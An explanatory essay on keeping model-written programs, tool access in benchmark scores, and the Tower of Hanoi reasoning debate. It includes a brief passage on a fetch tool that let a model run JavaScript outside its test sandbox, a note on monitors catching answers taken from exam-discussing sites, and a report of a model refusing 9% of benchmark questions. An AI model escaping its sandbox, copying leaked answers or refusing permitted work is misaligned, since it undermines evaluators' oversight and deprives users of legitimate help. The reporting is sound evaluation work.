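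A program can pass such tests and still contain mistakes. Han and colleagues picked 50 of Opus 5.5's functions at random and used Claude Code, a programming agent, to prove that each matched a reference version or find an input where the two differed. It found differences in seven, of which six were errors by Opus 5.5 and one was an error in the reference, which gave some widowed taxpayers a $400,000 benefit instead of $200,000. The test returns reached only 73% of the program's branches, the alternative paths it can take depending on a taxpayer's circumstances.

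In *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning*, Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2025) assigned a monetary cost to errors. They gave models 100 invented cases based on simplified sections of the US tax code. A model either answered directly or wrote a program in Prolog, a language for logical rules. If the program failed to run, the case counted as unanswered.

An overpayment cost the amount overpaid, a large underpayment cost a 20% penalty, and a small underpayment cost nothing. An unanswered case cost $270, the average amount Americans spend on filing taxes.

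| Model and method | Right | Wrong | No answer | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3, direct answer | 56 | 44 | 0 | $6,431.84 |
| o3, new program for each case | 75 | 15 | 10 | $47.43 |
| GPT-5, direct answer | 76 | 24 | 0 | $299.11 |
| GPT-5, new program for each case | 53 | 13 | 34 | $122.72 |
| GPT-5, tax rules already in code | 86 | 9 | 5 | $15.78 |

GPT-5 got fewer cases right when it wrote a program, yet its average cost fell by more than half. Many of its programs failed to run, and sending those taxpayers to a professional cost less than filing a wrong return. The averages are uncertain because a few large errors dominate them. For GPT-5's direct answers, the average cost was $299, with a 90% confidence interval of plus or minus $288.

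In the last row, people had already translated the tax rules into Prolog. The model saw five similar cases and only had to translate each taxpayer's facts. Of the five rows, this one is the closest to keeping a program, and it was the cheapest by far. But the $15.78 doesn't include the cost of translating the rules and example cases, which a tax service would have to spread over its customers.

Medicine has many calculations of this kind. *AgentMD* describes a collection of more than 2,000 clinical calculators that a model wrote as reusable programs from published research. In a manual evaluation of 100 of them, they passed 91.6% of the tests. A hospital would therefore still need to review each calculator before using it, but could then use it for every patient it applies to.

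### What companies do

Some software companies don't wait for a calculation of costs. In *Building an internal agent*, Will Larson describes a small task at the company Imprint, where programmers posted proposed code changes in a chat channel for colleagues to review. Larson set up a model to read the last ten messages, look up each change, and add a "merged" symbol to any that no longer needed review. The model sometimes added the symbol to changes still waiting for review, and then nobody looked at them.

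Larson had a Python script control such tasks instead. Engineers review the script like any other code. It can use the same tools as the model and call a model for a step that needs one. Imprint still starts every workflow with a model and switches to code when the model is too slow or unreliable. Claude Code can almost always rewrite a workflow as code in one attempt, so setup takes little effort.

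Anthropic staff kept seeing Claude write the same script to apply the company's styling. Anthropic's *Building agents with Skills* uses this as an example of why a skill, a folder of instructions and files, can include scripts. According to Anthropic's *Why use Skills*, running a saved script is far more efficient than having Claude generate equivalent code each time.

Anthropic's *best practices* recommends an exact script when consistency is critical or steps must happen in a fixed order, such as when moving a database to a new format. It recommends general instructions for reviewing code, where the best approach depends on the context. *Agent Skill best practices* for Gemini CLI, Google's command-line tool, gives nearly the same advice. Both pages come from companies that sell models, and neither includes measurements to support its advice.

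*Why Synthesis Coding Still Writes Code in the Age of LLMs* suggests keeping code for any procedure that its author will need more than twice or that other people will depend on. That threshold is well below the tenth use in the invented example, but keeping the code could still save money if a model writes the program cheaply and the review is short, or if a colleague would otherwise have to work out the method again.

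Larger organisations can wait for evidence that a task repeats. *Progressive Crystallization* (Malik, 2026) describes a system that deals with faults in Microsoft's cloud network. An agent handles each new kind of fault. After at least ten successful runs, with at least 90% following the same sequence of actions, the system can switch to a fixed procedure that calls a model only for certain steps. After 50 more successful runs and a human review, it can switch to code alone.

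Over eight months, the share of runs handled by code alone rose from zero to about 45%. The agents' cost per incident fell by more than 70%, while the number of incidents roughly doubled. Malik notes that this wasn't a controlled comparison, so other changes, such as cheaper models, may account for some of the saving.

### When a kept program loses

A program can stop working when the format of its input changes. In Malik's system, a firmware update changed a command's output, and the code that read it failed. The system gave that step back to a model, which could read the new format, and returned to code after a series of successful runs.

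Other failures are harder to detect than that one. Suppose the firm's invoice system starts putting the day before the month, so that 9 February 2026 becomes 9/2/2026. A program that reads the month first will take this as 2 September and treat invoice A as not yet due. It will then crash on invoice B, due on 22/3/2026, because there is no 22nd month. But if every due date fell in the first twelve days of a month, the program would print a wrong total without warning.

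Sometimes the format varies from the start. Trooskens and colleagues tested 5,680 scanned invoices from hundreds of suppliers, many with badly recognised text. Code that searched for fixed patterns took less than a millisecond per invoice but correctly extracted only 20.3% of key fields, such as the date and total. A model that read each invoice got 80.0% right. The paper describes this as an 80-point gap, but it is about 60. At 20.3% accuracy, the code's speed and negligible running cost are worth very little.

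Rules that need interpretation are another problem. Han and colleagues chose tax forms over statutes partly because forms need much less legal interpretation, and the statutes in Jurayj and colleagues' test had been edited to remove ambiguity. So neither study shows how well a program would handle a question such as whether a trip counts as business travel. Someone could write a rule for that, but it would decide cases that the law leaves to judgment, and decide them the same way every time.

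A program may never repay its setup cost if it is rarely used, counting uses by everyone who shares it. One taxpayer's single return a year would hardly justify writing tax software. Direct File, the US tax authority's free filing service, took more than two years and at least $16 million to build, according to Han and colleagues. If it saved each user the full $270 average cost of filing, about 59,000 returns would cover the $16 million, before running costs and yearly updates.

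### Code for the fixed steps, a model for the judgments

On the scanned invoices, Trooskens and colleagues also tried a program that controlled the process and called a model to read each field. It matched the 80.0% that the model alone scored on key fields, and scored 80.4% on the items listed in each invoice, against 74.5% for the model alone. The program's median time per invoice was 2.7 seconds, compared with 6.3 for the model alone, though some invoices needed repeated attempts and took up to three minutes.

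They recommend code alone when every step has a definite answer, and code with model calls when the procedure is clear but some steps require understanding. They recommend an agent only when the procedure has to be worked out during the task. *Blueprint First, Model Second* (2025) describes a looser version of the middle option, in which code fixes the order of the steps but the model has more freedom within each one.

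Mixed programs can limit how often they call a model. Sabouri and colleagues give the example of a workbook with a separate sheet of rental listings for each city. When a user asks for "LA", the program first looks in a saved list of names. It calls a model only if the name isn't there, and the model must choose from the sheets that exist. In their tests, the program used saved values to answer 37 of 49 such questions without calling a model.

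A program can also insert figures so that the model doesn't handle them. *Hybrid AI Patterns* (2026) describes a design in which the model writes the words around a value without being given the value. For a payment reminder, the model would write the sentence, and the program would insert "$1,200". The program rejects any wording that contains a digit, which prevents the model from adding numerals but not figures written as words, such as "twelve hundred dollars".

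Trooskens and colleagues illustrate the division of work with a health insurer deciding whether to pay for a weight-loss or diabetes drug. A model reads the patient's notes and fills in four items: whether the patient has type 2 diabetes, a blood sugar measurement, the body mass index (BMI), and whether earlier treatment failed. Code then applies the insurer's rule. It approves patients with diabetes and those with a BMI of at least 30 whose earlier treatment failed, and it refuses everyone else.

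If the blood sugar figure is impossibly high or low, the program sends the case to a person. But if the model reads a BMI of 31 as 29, the figure looks plausible, and the program may wrongly refuse the drug. An insurer can review the rule once and keep it until the policy changes, but it has to keep checking samples of the model's readings against the notes, because the model may misread any new patient's notes. The running cost r should include this checking, so a mixed program takes longer to pay for itself than it would if model fees were the only running cost.

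## What does a benchmark score measure when the model may run code?

OpenAI (2025) released the reasoning models o3 and o4-mini in April and reported their scores on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong high-school students. With a Python interpreter, o4-mini answered 99.5% of the 2025 questions correctly in a single attempt, and o3 answered 98.4%. When OpenAI took the most common answer from eight attempts, both models scored 100%.

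OpenAI warned that these results "should not be compared to the performance of models without tool access", because a computer makes the exam meaningfully easier. Human contestants can't use a calculator. Python prevents arithmetic mistakes, and it sometimes also lets a model skip the mathematics that the question's author wanted to test.

### One problem, solved by derivation and by search

Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, and only the number counts. Here is an invented problem in the same style:

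> How many ordered pairs of positive whole numbers (a, b) satisfy 1/a + 1/b = 1/60?

One such pair is (100, 150), and (150, 100) counts separately. A contestant with pencil and paper might solve the problem like this:

1. Multiply both sides by 60ab, which gives 60a + 60b = ab.
2. Move everything to one side and add 3,600 to both sides. The equation becomes (a − 60)(b − 60) = 3,600.
3. Both a and b must be greater than 60, because 1/a and 1/b are each less than 1/60. Both brackets are therefore positive, and each divisor of 3,600 gives exactly one pair.
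4. Since 3,600 = 2⁴ × 3² × 5², it has 5 × 3 × 3 = 45 divisors. The answer is 45.

The difficult step is the second, because nothing in the question suggests adding 3,600. A model with Python doesn't need it:

```python
count = 0
for a in range(61, 3661):
    for b in range(61, 3661):
        if 60 * (a + b) == a * b:
            count += 1
print(count)
```

This program tries 12,960,000 pairs and prints 45. Choosing where to stop the search still takes some reasoning. Since b is at least 61, 1/a is at least 1/60 − 1/61, or 1/3,660, so a can't exceed 3,660. A program that stopped at 1,000 would print 39, because it would miss (61, 3660), (62, 1860), (63, 1260) and the same pairs in reverse.

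Without Python, the problem mainly tests whether the solver finds the factorisation. A solver with Python can search for the answer instead, which tests whether it can turn an equation into a condition and choose a safe limit for the search. It might also find the factorisation and use the program only to check its answer. The final number is 45 in each case, so a score of 99.5% doesn't show how many questions o4-mini solved by searching.

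A search is no longer enough if the problem is changed slightly to ask for a proof that the number of pairs is odd when 60 is replaced by any positive whole number n. As with the primes and n² + n + 41, testing examples can't settle this. A one-line proof can. Swapping a and b matches every solution with a different one, except a = b = 2n, so the number of pairs is odd.

The USA Mathematical Olympiad, the next stage after the AIME, asks for proofs. In its June 2026 report on Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic says the model scored 99.8% on that year's exam. Three models graded each proof, and the lowest mark counted. Anthropic also calls the AIME "saturated" in the report, meaning that leading models score too close to full marks for the exam to separate them.

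### The software around the model

A benchmark score measures a model running in a particular harness, which is testers' name for the software around the model. The harness includes the prompts, the tools, the limits on time and length, and the method of extracting the final answer. A code interpreter is only one of the parts that can change the score.

OfficeQA Pro, for example, has 133 questions about old US Treasury bulletins. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 the documents as extracted text, and the model answered 67.1% of the questions correctly. Databricks, which created the benchmark, had Claude Fable 5 read the pages as images, and it scored 57.9%. Fable 5 is the same underlying model with safeguards that block some requests, so most of the nine-point gap probably comes from the harness.

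Safeguards can also affect a score. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, a DeepLearning.AI article, reports that Fable 5 refused 9% of the questions when the testing company Artificial Analysis tested it on the benchmark Humanity's Last Exam. It scored 53%, while Anthropic's figure for the model without tools is 57.8%.

Testers also have to enforce the limits on tools. Anthropic's later report on Claude Fable 5.1 describes a tool that could fetch any web address a model wrote. A model could use it to send JavaScript to public web services, which would run the code outside Anthropic's closed environment. Anthropic now restricts the tool to addresses that have already appeared in the conversation. A tester who removed the interpreter but left the original tool in place might have reported a no-code score for a model that could still run code.

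A model can take a long time to answer even without tools. Some of Mythos 5's attempts at Humanity's Last Exam without tools took longer than the one hour Anthropic allows customers for a response.

### Humanity's Last Exam without and with tools

Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 questions, some with images, in dozens of subjects. They are difficult even for specialists. Companies often report two scores on it. R&D World collected the first four pairs of scores below from Anthropic's and OpenAI's reports, and the last two pairs come from Anthropic's report on Fable 5.1. The scores are percentages.

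| Model | No tools | With tools | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 41.4 | 52.2 | 10.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49.8 | 57.9 | 8.1 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 56.8 | 64.7 | 7.9 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 59.0 | 64.5 | 5.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 56.6 | 63.6 | 7.0 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 60.9 | 65.0 | 4.1 |

Mythos 5 scores 2.2 points higher than Mythos Preview without tools and 0.2 points lower with them. The 0.2-point difference is five questions out of 2,500. If the questions are a sample from all those the exam could have included, each score has a standard error of about one point, so a difference of 0.2 could easily be noise.

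The two models also had different token limits when they used tools. Mythos 5 could use up to a million tokens per question. *Humanity's Last Exam*, an online summary of Anthropic's results for Mythos Preview, gives that model's limit as three million, with software that condensed its earlier work every 50,000 tokens. Mythos Preview may have caught up because it could do more work on each question.

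The same summary contains a clearer change of rank. Without tools, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 44.4%, ahead of Claude Opus 4.6 at 40.0% and GPT-5.4 at 39.8%. With tools, Opus 4.6 scored 53.1%, GPT-5.4 52.1% and Gemini 51.4%. Gemini's lead of more than four points is too large to be explained by the choice of questions, and it disappears when the models have tools. It is less certain that Gemini falls behind, because the remaining gaps are under two points.

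The gain from tools in Anthropic's tests doesn't measure the value of running code alone, because "tools" also includes searching the web and reading pages. A question about an obscure inscription might need a search, while one about a large matrix might need Python. To isolate the effect of code, a tester would have to run the exam again with an interpreter and no web access, as Srivastava and colleagues did with GPT-5 on their generated puzzles.

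A model with web access may also find the answers online. Anthropic blocks sites known to discuss the exam and has another Claude model read every transcript. Anthropic marks an answer wrong if the transcript shows that the model took it from a source about the exam. OpenAI used similar precautions in 2025. Most of the attempts its monitor rejected involved problems whose exact solutions were on several websites unrelated to the exam. Such an attempt measures how well a model can search, though the question's author meant to test something else.

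The gain from tools has shrunk as Claude models have improved, from 13.1 points for Opus 4.6 to 4.1 for Fable 5.1. Part of this decline is inevitable because a better model has fewer mistakes left to correct. But the net gain also fell as a share of the questions the model missed without tools, from 22% to 10%. Newer models probably know more and calculate better unaided, though changes in the harness may also have contributed.

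Fable 5.1 hadn't reached the exam's ceiling. *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic's web page for one of its newest models, gives Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 74.2% with tools, compared with 67.7% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 57.2% for GPT-6 Astra. The page's comparison table has no scores without tools, so it doesn't show how much of Fable 5.2's improvement came from the model's own knowledge and reasoning and how much from better use of search and code.

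### Charts, drawings and documents

Some of Anthropic's other tests come much closer to isolating the effect of running code. In these, "tools" means a container with Python and the relevant files, plus a tool for cropping images, but no web search. The table shows scores from the report on Fable 5.1, without and with these tools.

| Test | Claude Fable 5 | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
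| Chartography (reading specialised charts) | 36.6 → 84.2 | 29.6 → 83.0 | 42.6 → 86.2 |
| BenchCAD (reconstructing 3D objects) | 37.6 → 67.5 | 36.6 → 82.1 | 43.7 → 84.3 |
| GDP.pdf (answering questions about long documents) | 82.7 → 87.1 | 83.4 → 85.5 | 85.4 → 85.1 |

Chartography accepts an answer if it falls within a range that experts set for each chart. A model without tools has to judge by eye where a curve crosses a gridline. With Python, it can enlarge the chart, find the curve's pixels and convert their position into a value. The gap between the best and worst of the three models is 13 points without tools and about three with them. The score with tools is therefore a poor measure of which model reads a chart best by eye.

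On BenchCAD, by contrast, tools widen the gap between Fable 5 and Opus 5 from one point to almost 15. The model sees several views of an industrial part and writes a program that draws it. The score is the volume shared by the original and the reconstruction, as a percentage of the total volume they cover together, so a perfect copy scores 100. The model writes code in both settings, but only with tools can it run the code, look at the result and correct it. A tester who reported only the scores without tools would miss a large difference in how well the models check and revise their work.

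ScreenSpot-Pro tests whether a model can locate a small button or menu in a screenshot. In Anthropic's June report, Mythos 5 scored higher than Mythos Preview without tools (87.3% to 79.3%) but lower with them (90.7% to 93.0%). Anthropic gave Mythos Preview smaller images, at most 1,568 pixels on a side, compared with 2,576 for Mythos 5. The tools probably made up for much of that disadvantage by letting the model crop a screenshot and zoom in on details it would otherwise miss.

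In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz notes that across several of these tests, Mythos 5 was often substantially better than Mythos Preview without Python but about equal to it with Python.

Scores on the GDP.pdf benchmark show how easily a change of metric can be mistaken for an effect of tools. Surge AI, which created it, tested Fable 5 without tools and reported 29.8%. Anthropic tested Mythos 5 and reported 72.7% without tools and 87.6% with Python. Mowshowitz lists these figures together and writes that a model can do "much better" with Anthropic's harness and especially with Python.

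Surge AI and Anthropic calculated the 29.8% and 72.7% scores differently. Each of the benchmark's 100 tasks has a list of conditions that a good response must meet. Surge AI counted a task as passed only if the response met all of them, while Anthropic averaged the share of conditions met. A response that meets nine of ten conditions scores zero by Surge AI's method and 90% by Anthropic's. Only the 72.7% and 87.6% scores are comparable, and the difference between them, 14.9 points, is the gain from tools.

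In the later report, the 14.9-point gain shrank to 4.4 points for the same underlying model: Fable 5 scored 82.7% without tools and 87.1% with them. The score with tools hardly changed, but the score without them rose by ten points. For that report, Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.7 as the judge instead of Gemini 3 Flash, and averaged over completed runs. If some earlier attempts without tools had failed to finish and counted as zero, leaving them out could produce this pattern, but that is a guess. Fable 5.1 scored slightly lower with tools than without. The 14.9-point gain is therefore weak evidence that Python helps models answer questions about documents.

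Code also adds little on ArXivMath, a set of questions based on recent mathematics papers. Claude Mythos 5.1 answered 91.3% correctly without tools and 93.9% with them. The model attempted each of the 49 questions four times, so the gain is five more correct answers out of 196. Anthropic says the model may have seen some of the papers' abstracts in training, which would raise both scores.

### Tools can make a comparison less stable

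In these tests, the model decides when to use its tools, and that decision can depend on how the question is worded. In an October 2026 experiment by Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, for example, Qwen3-8B counted a molecule's atoms in prose under one of five wordings. The experiment tested whether tools make comparisons between models more stable. They predicted that tools would halve the effect of wording for every pair of models, but for many pairs the effect grew.

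They gave six open models the same questions under several conditions:

- **Direct answer:** the model answers immediately.
- **Reasoning:** the model writes out its reasoning first.
- **Tools:** the model can request up to six calculations or lookups before it answers.
- **Empty tools:** the model can make the same requests, but every reply is "no information".
- **Supplied result:** the prompt already contains the result that the right tool would return, so the model doesn't have to request it.

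Comparing working tools with empty ones separates the value of the information from the effects of the procedure, and comparing them with a supplied result separates a model's decision to get the information from its ability to use it. Each percentage in the table is the average accuracy of the six models over all five wordings.

| Questions | What the tools return | Reasoning, no tools | Tools | Empty tools |
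|---|---|---|---|---|
| 504 on molecules | The answer | 53 | 92 | 44 |
| 504 on graphs (points joined by links) | The answer | 88 | 94 | 75 |
| 361 on written music | The answer to some questions | 43 | 55 | 42 |
| 500 on financial tables | Rows, columns and calculations | 70 | 53 | 45 |
| 336 on competition mathematics | Calculations and solved equations | 77 | 68 | 65 |

Tools helped most where a program could answer the question by itself. In music, the tool counted bars correctly 99% of the time but identified the key correctly only 63% of the time. Compared with answering directly, using tools raised accuracy on questions about bars but lowered it by 4 to 10 points on questions about keys.

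On tables and mathematics, the tools gave the models intermediate values to combine, and most models did worse than when they reasoned without tools. Llama-3.1-8B fell from 55% to 22% on tables and from 56% to 30% on mathematics. Empty tools lowered accuracy by similar amounts, so much of the drop came from the procedure for using tools. With empty tools, four of the models used up all their requests in 17% to 68% of their attempts at the table questions.

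This result shows that giving a model tools can lower its score, but not that Python makes models worse at mathematics. The models had a calculator and an equation solver, not an interpreter that could run a whole program, and they had to request each calculation in a set format within a limited number of tokens. They were also much weaker than the models that gained from code in Srivastava and colleagues' tests.

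To measure the effect of wording on a comparison, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski calculated the difference between two models' accuracies under each wording. If D(w) is model A's accuracy minus model B's under wording w, the spread is

S = max D(w) − min D(w).

For example, if model A leads model B by 12 points under one wording and trails by 5 under another, the spread is 17 points. The median spread for molecules was 17 points when the models could use tools and 2 points when the prompt supplied the result.

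On molecules, the spread was wider with tools than with reasoning alone in 37 of 60 comparisons (15 pairs of models in each of four notations) and narrower in two. In the other subjects, it was wider with tools in a quarter to two fifths of comparisons. These counts are exploratory because the comparisons share models and questions and the statistical test isn't exact.

Some pairs of models changed order when the wording changed. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski counted a reversal when one model led by more than five points under one wording and trailed by more than five under another. With tools, this happened to 4 of the 15 pairs on molecules, 4 on music and 2 on mathematics. It never happened without tools, whether the models reasoned first or answered directly. Even so, someone who picked the best model under one wording and then used the other wordings would lose only about three points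 of accuracy on music and less than one elsewhere.

### Why the wording matters more with tools

A model with tools can do well because it uses the results well, or because it remembers to ask for them. If c is the share of questions on which it uses a tool, a₁ its accuracy on those questions and a₀ its accuracy on the rest, then

accuracy = a₀ + c(a₁ − a₀).

Suppose a model is right 98% of the time when it uses a tool and 50% of the time when it doesn't. If it uses the tool on 90% of questions, its accuracy is 93%. If rewording the prompt cuts tool use to 50% of questions, its accuracy falls to 74%, even though the model's knowledge and the tool are unchanged.

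With molecules, models were right at least 97% of the time after using a tool, and differences in how often they used tools accounted for 94% of the variation in the gaps between them. Those differences accounted for 75% of the variation for graphs and 57% for music, but under 10% for tables and mathematics, where the choice of tool and the use of its result matter more.

One wording included the instruction to respond "with only the option letter". On molecules and graphs, Qwen2.5-72B used a tool in at most 3% of attempts under this wording and in at least 61% under each of the others. It may have treated the instruction as a ban on any other output, including a tool call. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski gave all the wordings the same closing instruction, the model used a tool every time. But this change increased tool use much less for Qwen3-8B and Phi-4, and the wording that reduced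 tool use the most varied by model.

Supplying the result in the prompt kept the comparisons stable, with no wider a spread than direct answers in any of the 150 comparisons on molecules, graphs and music. This held even in music, where accuracy stayed at 57% to 60%, so the stability didn't depend on near-perfect scores. A model that does well with supplied results but erratically with tools can use the information but has trouble getting it.

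The format a model uses to request a tool also affects how often it uses one. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski first had the models write requests as lines of plain text, then tested three of them with the tool-calling format they had learned in training. On molecules, all three then used a tool every time, and the extra sensitivity to wording disappeared. But depending on the wording, Mistral-Small-24B still used a tool in 28% to 90% of attempts on tables, and Qwen3-8B in 24% to 84% on mathematics.

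The effect may be smaller in frontier models. Within the Qwen3 family, the models with 14 billion parameters or more used tools almost every time on molecules and graphs. But the older Qwen2.5-72B varied the most, so size alone doesn't solve the problem. Testing only five wordings can also understate the effect. When three of the models were given five more wordings on molecules, the typical spread with tools nearly tripled, while the spread for direct answers grew by about an eighth.

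The way a harness extracts an answer can change a comparison even when the model has no tools. Some multiple-choice tests score the option letter to which the model assigns the highest probability as its first token. On graphs, the median spread across wordings was 25 points with this method but only 5 points when the model gave its answer after a line marked "ANSWER:", so most of the apparent sensitivity to wording came from the scoring.

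Modrzejewski and Radzikowski recommend that testers try several wordings and report how often each model uses its tools, as well as its accuracy. They also recommend running the test with the results supplied and counting the attempts that end because the model reached a limit. None of the Humanity's Last Exam scores above comes with all of this information, so Fable 5.1's gain of 4.1 points could reflect how often the model used its tools as well as how much they helped.

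### An index that combines both kinds of test

Artificial Analysis combines nine tests into a single score, its Intelligence Index. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* states whether the model can use tools in each test in version 5.0.

| Test | What the model does | Weight | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase | Works on long office projects | 15% | Yes |
| AutomationBench-AA | Automates tasks in business software | 5% | Yes |
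| GDP.pdf | Answers questions about long documents | 5% | No |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Changes open-source software | 15% | Yes |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Completes tasks on a command line | 10% | Yes |
| Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | Completes scientific tasks on a command line | 15% | Yes |
| CritPt v2, hard subset | Solves research problems in physics | 10% | Yes |
| AA-Omniscience | Answers factual questions | 15% | No |
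| HLE-Diamond | Answers 1,000 expert questions | 10% | No |

The six tests with tools make up 70% of the index. A ten-point gain on each of them, on the index's own scale, would raise a model's overall score by seven points, compared with three points for the same gain on each of the three tests without tools. The index therefore mostly measures how well a model works with software, and two models with the same overall score could differ a good deal in what they can do without tools.

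Some of these tests can't be done without tools. Terminal-Bench sets tasks on a command line, so running commands is part of the skill it measures. CritPt is more like the AIME, because a physicist could derive many of its answers on paper. Those answers are formulas, numbers or short Python functions. With an interpreter, a model may be able to replace a derivation with a numerical calculation, as it can when finding the pairs that satisfy 1/a + 1/b = 1/60.

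Artificial Analysis runs HLE-Diamond, a smaller version of Humanity's Last Exam, without tools. Anthropic reports 74.2% for Fable 5.2 on the full exam with tools. Because both the questions and the access to tools differ, the scores aren't comparable, and the difference between them doesn't measure the gain from tools.

Anthropic's comparison table for its newest models gives results with tools for Humanity's Last Exam and without tools for Chartography, and labels them accordingly. In that table, Fable 5.2 scores 73.4% on Chartography and the older Fable 5.1 scores 44.8%. With tools, Fable 5.1 scored 86.2%, so a reader who overlooked the label could compare that score with Fable 5.2's 73.4% and conclude that the newer model was worse at reading charts.

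## Did models that failed the Tower of Hanoi fail to reason?

In June 2025, researchers at Apple published a test of reasoning models, which are language models trained to write out long reasoning before they answer. The models had to solve puzzles without running code, and they almost always failed on puzzles above a certain size. Critics objected that the same models could easily write a program to solve the Tower of Hanoi, the best known of the puzzles. The dispute is a good test case for whether writing a program counts as solving a problem.

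### The puzzle and its solution

The Tower of Hanoi has three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The stack starts on the first peg, with the largest disk at the bottom, and the player has to move it to the third peg. The player may move only one disk at a time, from the top of one peg to another, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one.

To move N disks, the player moves the N − 1 smaller ones to the middle peg, moves the largest to the third peg, and then moves the smaller ones on top of it. Moving the smaller disks is the same puzzle with one disk fewer. If T(N) is the number of moves, then

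T(N) = 2T(N − 1) + 1 = 2^N − 1.

Each extra disk therefore roughly doubles the work. Five disks take 31 moves, eight take 255, ten take 1,023 and fifteen take 32,767. But the program stays the same length:

```python
def hanoi(n, source, spare, target):
    if n == 0:
        return
    hanoi(n - 1, source, target, spare)
    print("Move disk", n, "from", source, "to", target)
    hanoi(n - 1, spare, source, target)
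```

### Apple's test

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) used puzzles in *The Illusion of Thinking* because adding pieces makes a puzzle harder without changing its rules. Besides Hanoi, they used Checker Jumping (swapping two rows of checkers), Blocks World (restacking blocks) and River Crossing. In River Crossing, actors and their agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too.

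The models included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini. Each had 25 attempts at each puzzle size, and Claude and DeepSeek-R1 could write up to 64,000 tokens. A simulator carried out the listed moves in order, and an attempt failed if any move was illegal. Solutions longer than necessary were accepted.

Claude solved the five-disk puzzle nearly every time. The reasoning models' accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks. DeepSeek-R1, for example, solved 18.2% of its attempts with eight disks and almost none with nine. Near that point, the models also wrote less reasoning, although most had plenty of tokens left.

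Shojaee and colleagues then put the recursive procedure in the prompt, but accuracy still collapsed at about the same number of disks. Since finding a solution should take more work than following one, they concluded that the models had trouble carrying out logical steps as well as planning them.

They got the same result with Checker Jumping, but that result is weaker evidence. The procedure they supplied for that puzzle tries possible moves and backtracks from dead ends, so the model still had to search for the solution.

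### How accurate each move has to be

If a model gets each move right with probability p, and errors are independent, its chance of completing N disks is p to the power 2^N − 1. For a 50% chance with ten disks,

p = 0.5^(1/1023) ≈ 0.9993,

so the model has to get about 99.93% of moves right. The table shows the chance of a complete solution at three levels of accuracy.

| Accuracy per move | 5 disks | 8 disks | 10 disks | 15 disks |
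|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 73% | 8% | 0.003% | almost 0% |
| 99.9% | 97% | 77% | 36% | almost 0% |
| 99.99% | 99.7% | 97% | 90% | 4% |

A model can therefore understand the puzzle equally well at every size and still go from usually succeeding to almost always failing. Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025) make this argument in *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"* and criticise Apple's researchers for not comparing their results with such a baseline.

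The baseline doesn't fit the results very well, though. With ten disks, Claude typically made its first mistake around move 100, which suggests an error rate of about 1% per move. At that rate it would have solved the five-disk puzzle only 73% of the time, but it solved it almost every time. Its error rate also varied with the size of the puzzle, and with twelve disks it made its first mistake before move 50.

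To test whether unlucky sampling caused the failures, Shojaee and colleagues ran DeepSeek-R1 at temperature 0. Its accuracy collapsed at eight disks instead of nine. Sampling is therefore unlikely to be the main cause, but the model could still have made slips, because the most likely token can also be wrong.

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, propose a different pattern of slips. In their account, small errors in how a model weighs the earlier tokens add up as the text gets longer, and the model makes a mistake only when the total crosses a threshold. Their formula has two adjustable numbers: a noise rate r, and the number of directions in which the model can plausibly go wrong. With two such directions, the accuracy on a task of length c is

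accuracy = 1 − exp(−1/(rc²)).

To compare the two accounts, suppose each gives a 50% chance of completing 200 moves.

| Moves | Independent errors | Accumulating errors |
|---|---|---|
| 31 (5 disks) | 90% | almost 100% |
| 127 (7 disks) | 64% | 82% |
| 255 (8 disks) | 41% | 35% |
| 1,023 (10 disks) | 3% | 3% |

The second account comes closer to what Apple's researchers saw, with near-perfect scores on small puzzles and then a steep drop.

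Raju and Netrapalli also ran their own Hanoi test. They shuffled the disks' labels so that a memorised solution wouldn't work, and gave the models a rule for which disk to move. The rule amounts to halving the move number until it is odd and counting the halvings. If the number is already odd, the smallest disk moves. Move 12 is halved twice, to 6 and then 3, so the third-smallest disk moves.

Even with this rule, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 became less accurate as they had to list more moves. Raju and Netrapalli attribute this to accumulated noise rather than a failure of reasoning. Their curve fits the results well, but this is only moderate evidence for their explanation, because a curve with two adjustable numbers can match many patterns, and theirs failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition. Their experiment confirms Apple's finding that a model given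 a correct procedure can still make mistakes.

### Lawsen's comment

The most widely shared reply was *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), most of which Claude Opus wrote. The paper makes three main objections.

The first is about length. Lawsen estimates that each move takes ten tokens to write, so twelve disks take about 41,000 tokens and thirteen take about 82,000, which is over the 64,000-token limit. Models also sometimes stopped partway through a list of moves and said they were keeping it short. But eight disks take only about 2,600 tokens. Lawsen accepts that the collapse came well before the limit and suggests that the models chose to stop early. Stopping early doesn't explain the illegal moves, the first of which typically came around move 40 of 255 with eight disks. Shojaee and colleagues have since dropped puzzles with more than twelve disks.

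The second objection is that some of the River Crossing puzzles had no solution. Six or more pairs cannot all get across in a boat that holds three people, but Shojaee and colleagues at Apple counted the models' attempts at these puzzles as failures. Lawsen was right about this, and the revised paper uses only puzzles with fewer than six pairs. Shojaee and colleagues reply that the models they tested mostly failed from three pairs on, and the three-pair puzzle takes only 11 crossings to solve.

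For the third, Lawsen asked models for a function in the programming language Lua that would print the solution for 15 disks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 wrote it with "very high accuracy" in under 5,000 tokens, while a full list of moves would have taken more than 300,000. The testing was preliminary. Lawsen gives no counts and says the budget didn't allow enough trials for a proper sample.

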